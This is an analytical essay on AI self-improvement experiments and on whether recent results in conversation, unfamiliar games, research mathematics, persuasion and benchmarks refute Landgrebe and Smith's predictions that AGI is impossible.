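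Skill at a task and skill at self-improvement are likely to differ more outside programming. Getting better at writing poems does not make an agent better at editing its own software. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting the system rewrite both the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements. They tested it on programming, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for training robots, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

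The system improved its own method of improvement, for example by keeping a lasting memory and tracking which changes had worked. Some of these improvements carried over to new subjects. After practising on paper reviews and robots, the part that makes improvements was much better at producing agents that could grade mathematics, which it had not practised. On programming, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had been designed for programming.

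This experiment comes closest to what Good described, because the system also got better at improving itself. Again, though, the language models stayed fixed and the researchers chose the tasks and scoring methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. A test of this kind could not easily establish either, because a system that solves half the tasks can at most double its score.

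### Training on a model's own output

A language model can also learn from text it has written, which changes its weights (the numbers set during training). If it only learns to imitate that text, it tends to get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse.

Researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write replacements for them. They trained the next model on those replacements and repeated the process for several generations. They measured how well each model predicted genuine articles, and the predictions got worse from one generation to the next. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data, the decline was slight.

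Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the outcome depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old or joins it. In a simple statistical model, fitting a line to data, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If every generation keeps all the earlier data, the error after n generations is at most the original error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n<sup>2</sup>

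This sum never exceeds about 1.64. In their experiments, language models also did not collapse when the data accumulated. These results show that models can avoid collapse, but not that they can improve.

Improving a model requires some way to distinguish its good output from its bad. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a language model wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The researchers trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. The model scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained on the answers alone, and nearly matched a model 30 times its size. People had supplied the questions and the answer key, and the method stops once the scores level off.

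SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025), learned to write its own training material. It read a passage, wrote notes on it and trained on the notes, which changed its weights. The researchers then asked questions about the passage without showing it again, and rewarded notes that had led to correct answers. When trained on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it answered 47% correctly, slightly more than when it trained on notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But as it trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones, so a long series of updates could undo part of its progress.

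### AI research at the AI companies

AI companies' laboratories are the most realistic setting for self-improvement, since their models already help build the next ones. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic regularly asks its Claude models to speed up code that trains another model, and reports that the speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive versions. This is a large improvement in a skill that matters for building AI. But the possible speed-up also depends on how slow the code was at the start, and engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains the largest models. In addition, no one can count on finding the same improvement twice in one program.

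In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

The company has nonetheless found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The formula for bottlenecks shows why the two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. But its share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months and may soon rise further, and the speedup grows steeply as the remaining share shrinks. If people had to do only a tenth of the work, progress could be up to ten times as fast.

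How far that share can shrink depends on whether machines can do the less routine parts of research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results in both cases. A run on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

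Two cases are far too few to show what such agents can do in general, and later models may do better. But if the pattern is typical, machines' ability to carry out experiments has improved faster than their ability to choose worthwhile ones and interpret the results. Until that changes, the speed of human judgement will limit how fast each generation of machines can improve the next.

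## Have machines already done what the critics ruled out?

Hubert Dreyfus is the usual example of a sceptic whom machines proved wrong, but people often credit him with a prediction he never made. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, checked the story that he said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) had reported only that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus was attacking the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right to doubt it, since it took forty. He also accepted that computers could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess, although he listed chess among "uncomputable games" in practice. His boldest prediction was that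 everyday activities without definite rules, such as using a natural language, were "totally intractable" for digital computers, and he concluded that "the boundary is near". In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied having offered a proof of impossibility and said he had seen "no hope for the foreseeable future".

Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, which makes their predictions easier to refute than to confirm. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a LessWrong post that grades Dreyfus's 1965 paper, one commenter points out that a single counterexample refutes a prediction of "never". Another adds that no number of failed attempts can prove such a prediction true.

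The first prediction below comes from Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The next three date from the publication of their book in 2022, and the last is from their October 2026 essay.

| Subject | Year | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 2019 | Machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" |
| Unfamiliar activities | 2022 | Programs cannot discover the rules of "just any activity taking place in an open environment" |
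| Animals | 2022 | No machine will ever reach the general cognitive performance of a crow |
| Persuasion | 2022 | Only an AGI could get people to help it achieve "a series of highly complex goals" |
| New material | 2026 | Models will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" |

### Conversation

Dreyfus thought computers would fail at language because its meaning depends on context. His example in 1974 was "The book is in the pen." A reader who knows the sizes of books and pens will assume the pen is a playpen, but in a James Bond film it might be a fountain pen. Any fact a person knows could be needed to understand some sentence, and he doubted that programmers could ever write all those facts down.

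Programmers never wrote all of this knowledge down, but language models picked up much of it from text. *AI prediction case study 2* credits Dreyfus with understanding why the programs of 1965 failed, but faults him for not foreseeing that researchers would find other methods. His objections to hand-written rules were good, but he applied them to digital computers in general.

Landgrebe and Smith addressed machine learning from the start. They argued in 2019 that AGI requires mastery of dialogue, and that machines could manage it only in "highly restricted contexts".

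The usual test of conversation is Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Jones and Bergen ran a version online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games, while real people did so in 66%. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they ran two stricter experiments, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and had to decide which was the person.

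| System | How often judges took it for the person | How often judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Two of the four systems met that standard, about 25 years later than he predicted. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

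The Turing test measures how human a system seems, not how capable it is. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, yet it scored slightly lower. In the 2023 experiment, judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style and social and emotional traits.

Even so, a Turing test limits only the length of the conversation, not its subject, so the exception for restricted contexts does not cover this result. The 2019 prediction was wrong about short typed conversations but could still be right about long ones. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots can react to what users type, but cannot keep up a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs. A five-minute test cannot show whether a chatbot could meet those needs over, say, a year of psychotherapy.

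### Unfamiliar games

Landgrebe and Smith also wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT is a narrow system because it can respond only to prompts about things in its training material. Their 2026 prediction about sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, is similar, but read literally it is already false. Language models can alphabetize twelve words picked at random from a list of 10,000, though there are 10<sup>48</sup> possible sequences and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. The prediction is more plausible if it means that models cannot cope with a task whose rules are new to them.

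ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly that ability. It puts players in small game-like environments without instructions, where they have to work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) that people could solve every environment, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*.

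On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record.

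The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The higher figure shows what Astra could do with software suited to it. Both figures come from the same day, so the difference between them does not reflect progress over time. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine can deal only with what it has met in training. It does less damage to Smith's 2022 prediction, in the University at Buffalo release, because that prediction was about open environments. The ARC environments are unfamiliar but confined, each with fixed rules, a limited choice of actions and a definite way to win. Astra's results show that a machine can discover rules nobody has told it, but not whether it could do so in a hospital ward or a street market.

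Landgrebe and Smith might add that intelligent behaviour, by the definition they take from Scheler, involves no trial and error. That definition excludes a machine that learns a game by trial and error, but it also excludes a person who learns the game that way.

### Research mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared that the tier could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

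These results have two weaknesses. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), so the scores from 2025 and 2026 are not exactly comparable. OpenAI also paid for much of the original collection and had access to many of its problems. Neither weakness could easily explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, but both are reasons to want evidence from problems that nobody had solved before.

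In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. People still have to check whether each formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and whether the result is new and interesting.

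The other manuscripts still need ordinary review by mathematicians, and OpenAI says they could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) mentions a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that did not follow the standard procedure. Until mathematicians have examined such claims, the count of 722 papers doesn't measure how much the model has proved.

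If a good share of the proofs hold up, they count more against Dreyfus and Penrose than against Landgrebe and Smith. Dreyfus held that where mathematics has no routine method, proving theorems is "amenable to only a small extent" to computers. Penrose expected close questioning to expose a computer's lack of understanding. New proofs would show that a machine can do research mathematics, even though they don't show that it understands anything. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics has explicit rules, and that they never denied machines could excel where the rules are complete.

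### Persuading people to help

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith also infer from the impossibility of AGI that there can be no singularity. They number the steps D1 to D4:

- D1. A singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
- D2. At least in the early stages, the AI would need people's help, so it would have to communicate persuasively with them to achieve a series of highly complex goals.
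- D3. Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- D4. So a singularity would require an AGI.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more telling result, since people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

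This result poses some difficulty for D3. If the systems in the study are not AGIs, a machine can be extremely persuasive without being one. But a donation is a single decision that takes a few minutes. The help D2 describes might involve hundreds of people working for years, who would share information and notice when the machine's plans went wrong. Nobody has shown that an AI can hold such a project together by persuasion. The study is also a preprint, and other researchers need to repeat its results.

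D2 has a weakness that does not depend on any experiment. It assumes that an AI that needs help has to win people over. Engineers at AI companies already help models build their successors, because their employers pay them to. A machine that designs better machines could get most of the help it needs in the same way, without persuading anyone.

### Contaminated tests and Goodhart's law

In the October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith reply to the claim that rising test scores show growing general ability. They accept that scores have risen but dispute what the scores measure.

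One of the critics' objections is that test scores can be inflated by contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised half the answers to a test and can solve 60% of the remaining problems. It will score 80%, although its real ability is 60%.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from SWE-bench. The best systems scored about 80% on it. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The auditors also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

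Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to distrust high scores. Memorised answers do make a model look better than it is, but tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The flaws affected about 82 problems. If they made all 82 impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would have scored only 84%.

They also cite SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it appeared in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. They admit that the new problems are longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They add that code written by models causes failures in real use, citing outages at Amazon in March 2026, but describe models as very effective when people carefully review the output.

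Multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge have similar problems. In one study, some commercial models could guess a wrong option that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. When researchers use one model to grade another, the grader tends to give longer answers higher scores, and citations and formatting can also affect its scores.

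The essay's third target is Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, which can raise a score by luck alone. If a company tries 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average.

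Landgrebe and Smith see all these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a school's funding depends on a spelling test of 50 words, its teachers will teach those 50 words, and the results will reveal little about how well the pupils spell. AI companies likewise have strong reasons to train their models for the tests that customers and journalists look at.

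They conclude that Chatbot Arena's rankings reflect how persuasive typical users find a model's answers. That is a fair criticism of the rankings as a measure of quality, but it is hard to reconcile with their own argument about the singularity, which relies on machines being poor at persuasion.

The reply is right that a high score alone proves little. But Landgrebe and Smith write that it would "be a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis". The audits found faults in particular tests, which does not establish a thesis about every machine that anyone could ever build. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models continue to make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

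The essay does not discuss ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath or the persuasion study, and its objections apply to some of them more than others. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for success in an unfamiliar game or for a new proof that a computer has checked. Goodhart's law could still apply to ARC-AGI-3, because a company can train a model on many similar games without seeing the ones in the test. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% within about six months may partly reflect such training. Goodhart's law is less of a concern for the donations in the persuasion study, because the researchers wanted to measure the ability to raise money.

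### Crows and playgrounds

No experiment has yet tested the claim about crows. Language models can do many things that crows can't, but a crow survives for years in places nobody has prepared for it, finding food, avoiding predators, recognising rivals and raising its young. None of the results described above involved a robot, and nobody has shown that a machine could manage anything like a crow's life without human help.

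The claim also answers a question from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who noted in 1974 that Dreyfus's arguments mostly concerned human culture and asked how they applied to simpler intelligent animals. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems applies to all such animals. This makes their thesis bolder but easier for engineers to refute, since they would not have to build a machine that could talk.

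In the 2026 essay, they add that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. They think machines can never acquire this kind of intelligence because nobody could supply the training data. But robots do not always need data on how people do something. Engineers have trained robots to walk by letting them try and fail millions of times in a simulator. It is much less clear whether the same method could produce a good nurse, because no simulator captures how patients behave.

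Social settings are at least as demanding. Minding young children in a playground, which Landgrebe and Smith think no machine could do, requires constant attention, physical skill and the ability to judge when a quarrel will sort itself out. It also requires great reliability, because a carer who made one serious mistake every thousand hours would soon lose the job. Most tests of AI measure how often a system succeeds, and hardly any measure how it behaves over thousands of unsupervised hours.

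### What would count as a refutation

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to naming a decisive test at the end of the 2026 essay, where they call for evaluations with material that developers keep out of training, constantly renew and protect against optimization. They predict that machines will fail such tests, and say that the failure is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025). That study tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs, and found that the models failed as the puzzles grew. But the Tower of Hanoi is well known, so failing at a very long version of it is different from failing at an unfamiliar task. Adding disks mainly makes the puzzle longer, from at least 1,023 moves with ten disks to at least 32,767 with fifteen.

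If machines did well for years on tests of the kind they describe, this should count against their thesis. But in the same section they are confident that nobody can design a test that detects lasting reliability without becoming a target itself. They are therefore predicting the results of tests that they think nobody can make, and they would probably respond to a good result by saying that the test had become a target.

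Their definition of AGI provides a better standard, because it requires a machine to cope with the human world and does not mention tests. A robot that worked unsupervised for several years in nurseries it had never seen before, with no more accidents than human staff, would come close to meeting that definition and would certainly refute their prediction about playgrounds. Engineers could use records of what happened to the children to find out whether the robot could do the job, without needing a mathematical model of a child.
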